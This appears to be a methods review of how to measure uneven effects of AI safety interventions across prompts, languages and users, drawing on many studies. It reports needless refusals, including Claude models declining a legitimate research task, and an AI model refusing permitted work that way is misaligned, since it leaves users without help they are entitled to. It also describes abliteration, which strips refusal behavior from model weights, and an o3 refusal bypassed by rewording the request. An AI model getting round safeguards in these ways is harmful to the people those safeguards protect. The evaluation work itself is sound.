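*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) found a looser relationship between baseline risk and effect in five trials, which ranged from job training to acupuncture. People at higher risk gained more on average in most of the trials, but baseline risk left much of the variation in effects unexplained. In simulations where the policymaker knew the effects accurately, choosing people by effect did much better than choosing them by risk, even if the policymaker cared more about high-risk people. But most of the trials did not record enough about people to predict the effects accurately.

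*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that there can also be moral reasons to help the people at greatest risk first, even if others would gain more. It describes a graph of effects against the percentile of baseline risk, which shows whether the people at greatest risk are also those who would gain most. In the running example, the effects in order of rising risk would be 0, 12, −10 and 35 points.

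### A test set's percentiles or real traffic's?

The tenth percentile of a test set describes that test set, and its mix of prompts may be nothing like what users send. Suppose the effects in the running example stay the same, but 97% of real traffic consists of plain requests:

| Group | Harm reduction, in points | Share of test set | Share of invented traffic | Share of remaining harm in that traffic |
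|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain requests | 0 | 40% | 97% | 73% |
| B: indirect requests | 12 | 30% | 2% | 12% |
| C: long conversations | 35 | 20% | 0.8% | 9% |
| D: less-resourced language | −10 | 10% | 0.2% | 6% |

The average harm reduction drops from 9.6 points to 0.5, and the share of harmful responses prevented from 49% to 27%. The curve is now flat at zero from the 0.2nd percentile to the 97.2nd, so a graph from the 2nd to the 98th percentile would leave out all the prompts that got worse and all those that improved by 35 points. Priorities also change, because nearly three quarters of the remaining harmful responses now come from plain requests, which are individually unlikely to go wrong but very common.

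Reweighting like this assumes that an indirect request in the test set behaves like an indirect request in real traffic. That is doubtful if the developer chose the test prompts for their difficulty. Sampling real conversations would be safer. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next response. They used the results to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehavior would occur after release.

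The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time when the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on hard prompts. Both figures cover only the kinds of misbehavior that both methods measured. The simulation was worse at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, and its worst prediction was 21 times too low.

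A developer could build a sorted effect curve from the same conversations by generating responses with and without the intervention. The curve would still describe a particular population at a particular time. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. They also found that misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of the weekly variation.

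Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues' predictions from WildChat were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. That may be accurate enough to estimate roughly how common each kind of prompt is.

### Messages, conversations or users

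Sampling messages at random gives a person who sends 200 messages 20 times as much weight as someone who sends 10. Suppose a service has 90 light users, who each send 10 messages in 5 conversations, and 10 heavy users, who each send 210 messages in 45 conversations. Also suppose an intervention lowers the risk by 2 points on every response to a light user and raises it by 1 point on every response to a heavy user.

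| What counts equally | Heavy users' share | Average harm reduction per response, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 70% | −0.1 |
| Conversations | 50% | 0.5 |
| Users | 10% | 1.7 |

The curve is below zero up to the 70th percentile if every message counts equally, but only up to the 10th if every user does. Weighting messages equally is right for estimating the total number of harmful responses, but weighting users equally is better for finding out how many people get a worse service.

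### Severe harm in rare conversations

The most worrying groups can be very small. OpenAI estimated that signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot appeared in 0.03% of messages and among 0.15% of weekly users, and that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one message in the psychosis or mania group. On a curve weighted by messages, that group would occupy a hundredth of one percentile, while the confidence bands in the wage and mortgage studies began at the 2nd percentile.

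Even a very large sample can be too small to measure rare behavior. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says its method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a model handled 5% of the messages with signs of psychosis or mania badly, those failures would occur in 1 in 200,000 messages.

The developer therefore needs to sample these conversations separately, plot a separate curve for them, and state how common they are in traffic. For future work, Williams and colleagues similarly suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for this when estimating overall rates.

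Finding the right conversations is also difficult. Suppose 100 messages in a million show real signs of psychosis or mania, and an automatic detector finds 90 of them but also flags 0.1% of the others. About 1,000 of the 1,090 flagged messages are false alarms. Unless people check the flagged messages and remove the false alarms, the curve will mostly describe ordinary messages.

### Forecasting harm that is too rare to observe

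A model can also answer a prompt safely almost every time but occasionally give a harmful response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely response to each request, 1.6% of the responses were harmful. When it gave 10,000 random responses to each, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% with one response per request, but 64% with 10,000, so a test with one response per prompt can miss a difference between models.

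Angell and colleagues avoided collecting 10,000 responses per prompt by sampling from an altered version of the model that gives harmful responses more often. They weighted each response by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. A developer could use it on the model with and without an intervention to estimate very small effects on individual prompts.

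When the dangerous prompts themselves are rare, a developer can try to extrapolate from a smaller sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability of a harmful response for every test prompt and look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the probability that only 1 prompt in n exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large n,

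log(−log Q(n)) = c − k × log n

where c and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest test prompts. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. For example, if Q is 0.01% for 1 prompt in 100 and 0.1% for 1 in 1,000, the forecast is 0.56% for 1 in 10,000 and 2.1% for 1 in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast risks among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That accuracy is useful for deciding whether a danger needs attention, but far too imprecise for most comparisons between two versions of a model. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to be the riskiest in the sample, and the researchers assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones.

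The riskiest prompts may differ with and without an intervention, so subtracting a forecast made with it from one made without it would not extend the sorted effect curve. Like a quantile treatment effect, the difference could hide prompts that the intervention made more dangerous.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into less rare steps. If 10% of prompts pass a first threshold of severity, 10% of those pass a second and 10% of those pass a third, the probability of passing all three is 0.1%. At each step, the method generates more prompts like the worst ones so far, so it needs as few as 200 responses. They tested it only on responses that were extremely long or repetitive. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and the estimates changed when they used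 a different one, so they warn against reading the probabilities as rates in real use.

### Harmful to whom, and according to whom?

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for advice on health and money, then had another language model, OpenAI's o3, grade the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. Without any information about the user, o3 typically gave a 5, or "safe". Given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it gave the same answers a 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, the score stayed at 5 or rose to 6.

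Giving the chatbots more information about the user raised the safety score only a little. With five facts in the prompt, such as income and debts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, about a point below the score from the grader given no information about them. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's scores against experts, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. They also measured the safety of answers, not the effect of an intervention.

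The result still matters for a curve across users. If two people send the same prompt and get the same response, a grader who sees only the text must give both the same verdict. Suppose an intervention adds a general warning to risky investment advice. The warning might make the advice acceptable for someone with large savings, but not for someone deep in debt. A grader who doesn't know their finances would report the same harm reduction for both.

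People can also disagree when they have the same information. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for prompts designed to be moderately to fairly harmful. Many of the prompts were chosen because they were borderline, so the results don't measure how often people disagree about ordinary requests.

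Some of the disagreement was systematic. People with more experience of abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. GPT-4.1 could also learn individual standards to some extent. Given 100 of a person's ratings, it predicted that person's ratings of other prompts with an average error of about 20 points, compared with 25 when given only the whole group's average ratings. Unlike random grader error, this disagreement would remain even if everyone graded with perfect consistency.

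How a developer combines such judgments can change the curve's shape. Suppose the share of raters who call a response harmful falls from 55% to 45% on one prompt and from 40% to 10% on another. If the developer goes by majority vote, the harm reduction is 100 points on the first prompt and zero on the second. If the developer averages the verdicts, it is 10 points on the first and 30 on the second, which reverses their order. Averaging is usually better because it doesn't turn a small shift in opinion into a complete success. The developer could also draw separate curves for a strict and a lenient standard. If the same prompts are at the bottom of both, the raters' disagreement matters less for deciding what to fix.

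### Needless refusals

A model that refused every request would look perfect on a curve of harm reductions, because the reduction for each prompt would equal its whole baseline risk. The developer therefore also needs to measure *needless refusals*, in which the model declines a request it should have answered. For example, Li and colleagues asked several models to predict people's harm ratings, a legitimate research task. Claude Opus 4 declined 14.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 11.3%, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never declined.

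The rate of needless refusals depends on the population, just as the benefit does. In the running example, suppose the intervention also makes the model needlessly refuse one more plain request in every 100, with no change for the other groups. On the test set, it prevents 24 harmful responses for each additional needless refusal (9.6 / 0.4). In the invented traffic, it causes about two needless refusals for each harmful response it prevents (0.97 / 0.50). The test set therefore makes the choice look far easier than it is, though the intervention may still be worthwhile because a dangerous answer can be much worse than an unnecessary refusal.

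An analyst could combine the outcomes into one curve by giving refusals a price:

net benefit = harm reduction − c × increase in needless refusals

Here c is how bad a needless refusal is relative to a harmful response. In the invented traffic, the intervention is worthwhile on average if c is below about 0.52. But c is a value judgment, and it varies by prompt. Refusing to write a joke does little harm, while refusing to explain the signs of an overdose could lead to a death. It is therefore better to plot the increase in needless refusals separately, in the same order as the harm reductions. In this example, the second graph would be at zero except between the curve's jumps at either end of group A, which would show that all the added needless refusals fall on prompts with no harm to prevent.

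## How unequal are the effects of real safety interventions?

The clearest evidence of unequal effects comes from comparing prompts. A change in safety training can help with one kind of request and have no effect, or do slight harm, on another. There is much less evidence about users. The two largest trials tested filters on a social network and found no clear differences between groups of users. No published study appears to have used sorted effects on a language-model safety intervention. The studies below report averages for groups that the researchers chose, and none used GATES or causal forests.

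Some of these studies measured an effect, meaning how an intervention changed an outcome. Others compared levels of an outcome, for example by showing that a chatbot gives worse answers to one group than to another.

### Requests with clear and unclear intent

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can fail. OpenAI's o3 model refused a suspicious-sounding question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but answered in full when the same question was worded like a technical exercise. The paper's alternative, *safe-completion* training, scores each response from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness and multiplies the two scores, so a clearly dangerous response scores zero however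 helpful it is, and a safe partial answer scores higher than a bare refusal.

They trained two models that differed only in the type of safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four responses per prompt from each model. Another model sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and *dual-use*, which covers requests that look legitimate but could help someone cause harm. The sorting model received only the prompt, so the intervention could not change a prompt's group. The last column below compares the released models GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, and o3, which had the old.

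| Intent | Safety, controlled experiment | Helpfulness of safe responses (1 to 4), controlled experiment | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Slightly better | Better |
| Dual-use | Better | Slightly better | 9 points better |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point better | 10 points better |

The controlled experiment measures the effect of replacing one kind of safety training with another. The last column also includes the effects of everything else that changed between o3 and GPT-5. Safe-completion training may account for little of the 10-point gain on malicious prompts, since both kinds of training produced about the same safety on those prompts in the controlled experiment. However, Yuan and colleagues think the method is especially well suited to stronger models.

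The effect on malicious prompts was near zero overall, but it differed by category. The new training made responses to hateful requests safer and responses to malicious requests about unlawful activity slightly less safe. Unlawful activity is the largest category, with 67% of all the prompts. The paper's charts show standard errors, which don't include variation between training runs, so a drop in safety this small could be specific to the two models compared.

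Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra failures are probably mild. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But this share can fall just because a model gives more mild unsafe responses. If a model gives 20 unsafe responses, 10 of them serious, and an intervention adds 20 mild ones, the serious share drops from 50% to 25% even though there are still 10 serious responses. For the main set of prompts, the paper also shows severity as a share of all responses, which avoids this problem, and severe harm still falls.

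People who had not seen OpenAI's policies reached a similar view. In the controlled experiment, they rated responses to 2,000 prompts about unlawful activity, and judged 90% safe with the new training and 87% with the old. The share they called clearly unsafe fell by a third. These figures combine all three kinds of intent, so they are consistent with the small regression on malicious prompts.

### Does alignment cost more outside English?

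Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, estimated the effect of safety training (*alignment*) by comparing four open models with altered copies. Each copy had undergone *abliteration*, which removes from a model's weights a single direction associated with refusing.

The main outcome is loss of helpfulness. Yoon and colleagues used 300 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, in English and five other languages. GPT-5-mini judged whether the copy with alignment or the copy without it gave the more helpful answer. The "safety cost" is the win rate of the copy without alignment, so 50% means that the two copies are equally helpful.

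| Model | Safety cost in English | Average in five other languages | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety has a consistently higher "cost" for non-English users. Their figures support this for Gemma and Qwen2.5, but Llama has almost no gap and Qwen3's gap is reversed. Even for Gemma and Qwen2.5, "cost" is misleading because the aligned version won more often than its abliterated copy in all six languages. Either alignment made the answers more helpful, though by less outside English, or abliteration damaged the copies.

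Removing alignment may disturb other abilities, so the paper includes several checks. On general tests of ability, most copies scored slightly lower than the originals. Qwen2.5's copy lost 2.5 points in English but only 0.3 to 1.4 in the other five languages, which could make alignment look a little better in English than it is. Gemma's copy lost more outside English, which would narrow the reported gap. On 300 ordinary instructions that should not trigger safety behavior, the gap shrank from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma and from 10.9 to −0.1 for Qwen2.5. Most of the gap therefore seems specific to sensitive-looking prompts, but about a third of Gemma's may have another cause.

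In the strongest check, which doesn't use abliteration, Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of a small Qwen3 model that differed only in whether 20,000 of the training examples were about safety. The version without safety data won 57.9% of comparisons in English and 41.6% in the other languages. This confirms the reversed gap for Qwen3. Nobody has repeated the test for Gemma or Qwen2.5, the two models that support the paper's main conclusion.

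The same study contains something closer to this reference's main subject, the harm reduction in each language. Yoon and colleagues put a set of harmful prompts to every model and its copy, and GPT-4.1 judged the responses. Subtracting the published rates gives these harm reductions from alignment, in points:

| Language | Llama-3.3 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma-3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.5 | 59.4 | 78.4 | 72.1 |
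| Chinese | 21.6 | 60.0 | 77.5 | 72.4 |
| Vietnamese | 18.7 | 58.1 | 76.8 | 69.5 |
| Arabic | 18.4 | 60.0 | 76.2 | 70.2 |
| Korean | 16.8 | 61.3 | 76.5 | 65.1 |
| Thai | 25.1 | 56.8 | 79.0 | 70.5 |

The harm reduction is smaller than in English in 14 of the 20 comparisons, but only by about 1.6 points on average. The rates were published without confidence intervals, but they are consistent with 315 prompts per language. With that many prompts, the difference between two languages would have a standard error of about 4 points if the samples were independent. The largest gap, 7 points for Korean on Qwen3, would be less than two standard errors and could easily arise by chance among 20 comparisons. Because the prompts are translations of one another, a paired analysis would be more precise.

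Yoon and colleagues say that most of the non-English languages suffer a "double penalty" of weaker protection and lower helpfulness, but the evidence for weaker protection is thin. The harm reduction varies far more between models than between languages, and part of that variation probably arises because abliteration removed safety training more completely from some models than from others. Llama's abliterated copy gave unsafe responses to only 30% of the English prompts, compared with 84% for Gemma's.

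### When harmless fine-tuning changes safety

Ordinary fine-tuning can also change a model's safety as a side effect. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 harmless question-and-answer pairs, translated into nine languages. Counting variants trained with different settings, they tested 357 models on 440 harmful requests. This fine-tuning is not a safety intervention, but the results show how unevenly a change to a model can affect prompts in different languages.

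These results are for the smallest model in each family, averaged over three training runs and converted into harm reductions in points. Negative numbers mean the model complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning.

| Model | Language of fine-tuning | Tested in English | Tested in the language of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | English | −35.3 | −35.3 |
| Gemma-3 1B | Portuguese | −41.8 | −42.6 |
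| Gemma-3 1B | Hindi | −46.6 | −25.4 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | English | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Portuguese | −15.0 | −12.6 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Hindi | −16.0 | +9.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | +13.4 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | +10.7 | +22.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | +46.7 | +37.5 |

Fine-tuning Llama in Hindi made it less safe in English and apparently safer in Hindi. When Hawkins and colleagues used a gentler training setting, the effect in Hindi changed from +9.3 to −2.3, so even its sign depended on how strongly they trained the model. Qwen's gains probably aren't real improvements, because after fine-tuning it also complied with fewer harmless requests, which suggests it had simply become worse at answering.

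An English test can miss the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's safety. Hawkins and colleagues found that Gemma-3 4B's compliance with harmful requests barely changed when they fine-tuned and tested it in English. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, the model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before.

Translation errors may cause some of the variation. Native speakers judged 17% of a sample of the Irish training data inaccurate, compared with 2% or less in every other language. The researchers also translated the responses into English before an automatic grader scored them. They expect errors in this step to matter little, because a grader can usually recognize compliance in an imperfect translation. Neither problem could plausibly explain changes of 40 points in Portuguese.

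In a sorted effect curve, the language of the prompt is a characteristic of the unit, while the language of the training data is part of the intervention. Fine-tuning in Hindi and fine-tuning in Portuguese are therefore two interventions, and a developer that does both needs a curve for each.

*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a remedy for this kind of damage, mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data. It compared the effects across models and training tasks rather than prompts or users. Randomly chosen safety examples helped a lot in some combinations of model, task and dataset, and made safety worse in others. For Llama 3 8B, averaged over seven tasks, attacks succeeded 59.2% of the time after training with random safety examples and 13.7% of the time with examples aimed at the model's existing weaknesses. A curve for one model and one task may therefore reveal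 little about the curve for another model or task.

### Two filtering trials on Nextdoor

The best evidence about users comes from two randomized trials on Nextdoor, a social network where people talk to their neighbors under their real names. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports both trials. Each had 100,000 users, half with a filter and half without, and measured the filter's effect on what users saw and did.

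The first trial, in 2022, hid a comment only after a user had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. In the following 30 days, users with the filter saw an average of 2.07 offensive comments, 12% fewer than the 2.35 seen by users without it. The effect was small, probably because many people read a comment before anyone reported it.

The second trial began in November 2023. Google's Perspective API automatically scored posts and comments for toxicity almost as soon as people wrote them, and the filter hid those with high scores. Users with the filter saw 95% fewer offensive posts and about 70% fewer offensive comments.

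Neither filter clearly changed how often people visited, how much they read or how much they posted, including how much offensive material they wrote. The only clear effect was in the second trial, where the average toxicity of the comments people read fell by 4.8% with the filter and 2.6% without it (p = 0.005). A filter that hides the most toxic comments should produce this result almost automatically.

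Grüning and Katsaros calculate that each trial could reliably detect an average change as small as 0.02 standard deviations. They also report a Bayesian analysis that favors no effect on behavior, but it used random samples of only 1,000 users. In the second trial, the same analysis favored no effect on views of offensive comments, even though those views had fallen by 70%. The tests on all 100,000 users are much better evidence.

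### What the user groups could miss

An average of zero could hide opposite effects, so Grüning and Katsaros also divided the users by their behavior in the 30 days before they joined. These were the groups in the first trial:

| Behavior in the previous 30 days | Users |
|---|---|
| Visited on 10 days or fewer | 56,514 |
| Visited on 11 to 20 days | 20,822 |
| Visited on 21 to 30 days | 22,664 |
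| Wrote no posts or comments | 81,769 |
| Wrote at least one | 18,231 |
| Saw no offensive comments | 58,866 |
| Saw at least one | 41,134 |

The effect did not differ significantly between groups on any measure, including the number of offensive comments people saw. The filter could reduce that number even for the 58,866 people who had seen none beforehand, because users entered the trial by opening a thread that contained a comment the filter could hide.

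A sorted effect curve could show more detail from the same records. The group that had seen "at least one" offensive comment combines people who saw one with people who may have seen dozens. The number seen averaged 2.35, with a standard deviation of about 6.4. If the filter removed 12% of each person's offensive comments, someone who would otherwise see 50 would see six fewer, and someone who would otherwise see none would be unaffected. The curve would then be close to zero for most users and rise steeply at the right.

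The true pattern could be less regular. The first filter acted only after a report, so it probably did the least for people who read threads soon after others post in them, and none of the groups separates those people from other readers. The researchers also looked at one characteristic at a time. A curve could combine several characteristics and estimate the effect for, say, daily visitors who never post and have seen many offensive comments.

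Effects on small groups are the hardest to detect. Suppose the filter changed the behavior of only 1% of users. To move the overall average by 0.02 standard deviations, it would have to change their behavior by 2 standard deviations, a huge effect. If all 1,000 of these users had seen offensive comments beforehand, they would make up 2.4% of the users who had. The required change would still be about 1.3 standard deviations, because the average of a smaller group is less precise. If the filter drove some of them away and made others more active, even larger changes could cancel out.

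A sorted effect curve might not do better. It would need recorded characteristics that identify those 1,000 people, and a curve that stopped at the 2nd and 98th percentiles could still leave most of them out. Estimating effects for only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring few percent, as Li and Imai do, would suit this problem better.

For the second trial, Grüning and Katsaros used 40,000 of the users and tested seven overlapping groups separately. The drop in the toxicity of comments people read was significant in four of them, but this doesn't show that the effect differed between groups, since the same effect can be significant in a large group and not in a small one. The groups were very unequal in size, as 37,172 of the 40,000 users had seen no offensive content in the previous 30 days.

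These trials are limited in two more ways as evidence of unequal effects. They measured only behavior on the site, so they can't show whether the filter made some people feel safer or more isolated. And neighbors read and answer each other's posts, so hiding a post from half of them may also have changed what the other half saw.

### Are vulnerable users affected more?

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. The trial measured the effect of using a chatbot and did not test a safety intervention.

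Guingrich and Graziano expected the chatbot to affect vulnerable people more. They used five measures from the first day, including loneliness and mental health conditions, to divide the chatbot users into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47. The two groups reported about the same impact on their social lives (p = 0.40).

This result is weak evidence that vulnerability doesn't matter. Comparing 31 people with 47 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.65 standard deviations. The measure also left out direction, so a person who found the chatbot very harmful counted the same as one who found it very helpful. Finally, the study compared what two groups of chatbot users reported. Comparing the chatbot's effects on them would require subtracting the results of similar people in the word-game group. If that group divided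 in the same way, the smallest difference the researchers could reliably detect would rise to about 0.9 standard deviations.

The trial found that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported more positive effects on their relationships, with a rank correlation of 0.71 on the last day. But they gave these ratings after they had started using the chatbot, so an analyst could not use them to sort users by effect.

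*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in how concerning chatbots' behavior was, rather than in the effects of an intervention. The audit used a language model to simulate 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky plan. The simulated users were instructed to draw out unsafe replies and held 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Another model scored how concerning the chatbots' behavior was, from 1 to 10.

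Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Simulated users without a vulnerability received significantly less concerning replies. The effect of a vulnerability also depended on the user's aim. Users with OCD were at low risk in general, but not when they sought emotional dependence on the chatbot or help with a risky plan.

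The exact scores depend on which models play the user and judge the responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, the best result, when it played the user itself and a Claude model judged, and 1.9 when GPT-5 did both jobs. When 27 clinicians rated individual exchanges, their ratings correlated with the automated ones at 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians.

These results show where chatbots behave worst, which is useful for deciding what to test. But the users at greatest risk may not gain the most from an intervention, so the results don't establish whom it would help.

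The audit includes one experiment on an intervention. Weilnhammer and colleagues took conversations in which a chatbot's reply had scored at least 7 and continued each one twice, once with the original reply and once with a calmer version. The chatbot's replies over the next five turns were about 0.4 points less concerning on average after the calmer version. This paired design measures an effect, but they reported only the average over all users.

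### Which of these data could support a curve?

Most of these studies collected more detail than they reported. The table lists what each study measured and what a new analysis could do with the data.

| Study | What it measured | Units | Prospects for a sorted effect curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Effect of a new kind of safety training | About 9,000 prompts | Good, but the prompts come from private ChatGPT traffic |
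| Yoon and colleagues | Effect of alignment, estimated by removing it | Harmful and harmless prompts in six languages | Good, with new responses |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Effect of harmless fine-tuning | 440 prompts, translated into eight more languages | Good, but for a side effect |
| Zhang and colleagues | Effect of adding safety data | Combinations of model and task | Poor, because there are few combinations |
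| Grüning and Katsaros | Effect of two filters | 100,000 users in each trial | Good for what users see |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Effect of using a chatbot | 155 users | Poor, because the sample is small |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Mostly levels, plus the effect of rewriting a reply | 482 simulated conversations in the rewriting experiment | Fair, for differences between kinds of user |

Nextdoor's data are the easiest place to start because both trials are randomized and their data and code are public. An analyst could use earlier behavior to predict how many fewer offensive comments each user would see with the filter, then use cross-fitting to estimate GATES for fifths of the users ranked by that prediction. In the first trial, each fifth would have about 10,000 users with the filter and 10,000 without. If the number of offensive comments seen varied equally within every fifth,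 each 95% interval would extend about 0.18 comments on either side, which is precise enough to distinguish a group that gained nothing from one that saw one fewer offensive comment a month. The interval would probably be wider for the heaviest readers, whose comment counts vary most.

The study by Yoon and colleagues is the most practical choice for estimating a sorted effect curve for a language model. The models and their altered copies are public, so anyone can collect as many responses as they need. Collecting 20 responses from a model and 20 from its copy for each of 315 harmful prompts in six languages would produce 75,600 responses. An analyst could keep the six versions of each prompt together when resampling and check whether the same requests gain least in every language. The curve would describe the effect of removing alignment by abliteration, which may differ from the effect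 of never adding alignment.

The rewriting experiment by Weilnhammer and colleagues could show whether a calmer reply helps some kinds of user more than others. Its 482 conversations cover 30 kinds of user, with only about 16 conversations for each, so comparing the five vulnerabilities would be more realistic than comparing all 30. The published test statistic implies that the difference in the next reply varied across conversations by more than twice its average. Some of that variation is randomness in the replies, and continuing each conversation several times from the same point would show how much is not.

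OpenAI has the best data for this. Its 9,000 prompts come from real conversations, and its two experimental models differ only in their safety training. Four responses per prompt are too few to sort individual prompts, but OpenAI could estimate GATES with scores predicted from the prompts' text. That might show which malicious requests about unlawful activity account for the small regression, which a table of categories can't show.

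## When is the fuller report worth its cost, and what should it contain?

Suppose a developer must ship one version of a model to everybody, and every harmful response is equally bad. The number of harmful responses that an intervention prevents is then the number of prompts times the average harm reduction. With 10 million prompts a day and an average reduction of 0.5 percentage points over real traffic, it prevents 50,000 harmful responses a day, whether the reduction is spread across all prompts or concentrated in one prompt in fifty. The developer should pick the version with the largest average reduction, after allowing for drawbacks such as needless refusals, and a sorted effect curve could not change that choice.

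This argument is sound, but it assumes that the developer can't treat some prompts differently, that harms simply add up, and that the average comes from the right mix of prompts.

### When the average is not enough

Besides shipping or scrapping a change, developers can often switch a filter off for some prompts, send others to the old model, or train further on a language before release. These options are a good reason to look for unequal effects if the developer can recognize the affected prompts and those prompts are common enough to matter. In the example with four groups of prompts, switching the intervention off for the less-resourced language raises the average harm reduction by 1.0 point on the test set. In the invented traffic, where only 0.2% of prompts are in that language, it raises the average by 0.02 points. A developer that lets people download its model can't switch anything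 off afterward, but it can still fix the next version.

Harm to a few people may also matter more than its share of the total. Intervention B, from the first section, prevents 125 harmful responses but adds 25 on prompts that describe delusions. B reduces total harm unless the added responses are at least five times as bad as the prevented ones. If the added responses are more dangerous, the developer can give severe harms more weight and still use an average. But if the concern is that the same few users bear all the added harm, the developer needs to know the effects on those users. This concern is weaker if the added risk is small and every user faces it occasionally.

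Finally, an average for one mix of prompts may be wrong for another. Suppose a company builds a service on the model, and its prompts are 20% plain requests, 10% indirect requests, 10% long conversations and 60% requests in the less-resourced language. If the effect in each group stays the same, the average harm reduction is −1.3 points, compared with the +9.6 the developer reported. The company could not have predicted this from a sorted effect curve alone, because the curve doesn't show which prompts are at each percentile. It needs a table of effects by group, and even the table will mislead if, for example, the company's long conversations are unlike the developer's.

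### How much data does it take?

Measuring a difference between groups takes many more prompts than measuring an average. Suppose a test estimates the average effect with a standard error of 1 point, and the developer splits the prompts into two equal groups. With half the data, each group's estimate has a standard error of √2, or about 1.4 points, and the difference between the groups has a standard error of √(2 + 2), or 2 points. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many prompts as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting one half as large takes 16 times as many. If one group contains a share s of the prompts, the factor of four becomes 1 / (s(1 − s)), which is about 11 when the group is a tenth of the prompts and 101 when it is a hundredth. These figures assume that results vary equally within each group.

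For a paired design, Kotawala gives a formula for the number of prompts that provides an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level:

number of prompts = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) − 2ρ√(p₀(1 − p₀) × p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the risks without and with the intervention, and ρ is the correlation between the two verdicts on the same prompt. In the four-group example, the least-helped tenth consists of the prompts in the less-resourced language, where the risk rises from 30% to 40%. With a correlation of 0.3, the term in square brackets is 0.21 + 0.24 − 0.135 = 0.315, and the formula gives 7.85 × 0.315 / 0.01, or about 248 prompts. A random test set would need 2,480 prompts to include that many in this language. Detecting the average effect over all prompts would take only about 140.

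The cost depends heavily on what the developer knows beforehand and what it wants to show:

| Goal | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Detect the average effect | 140 |
| Show that the less-resourced language gains less than the rest, in a random test set | 550 |
| Show that risk rises in that language, sampling only that language | 248 |
| Show the same in a random test set | 2,480 |
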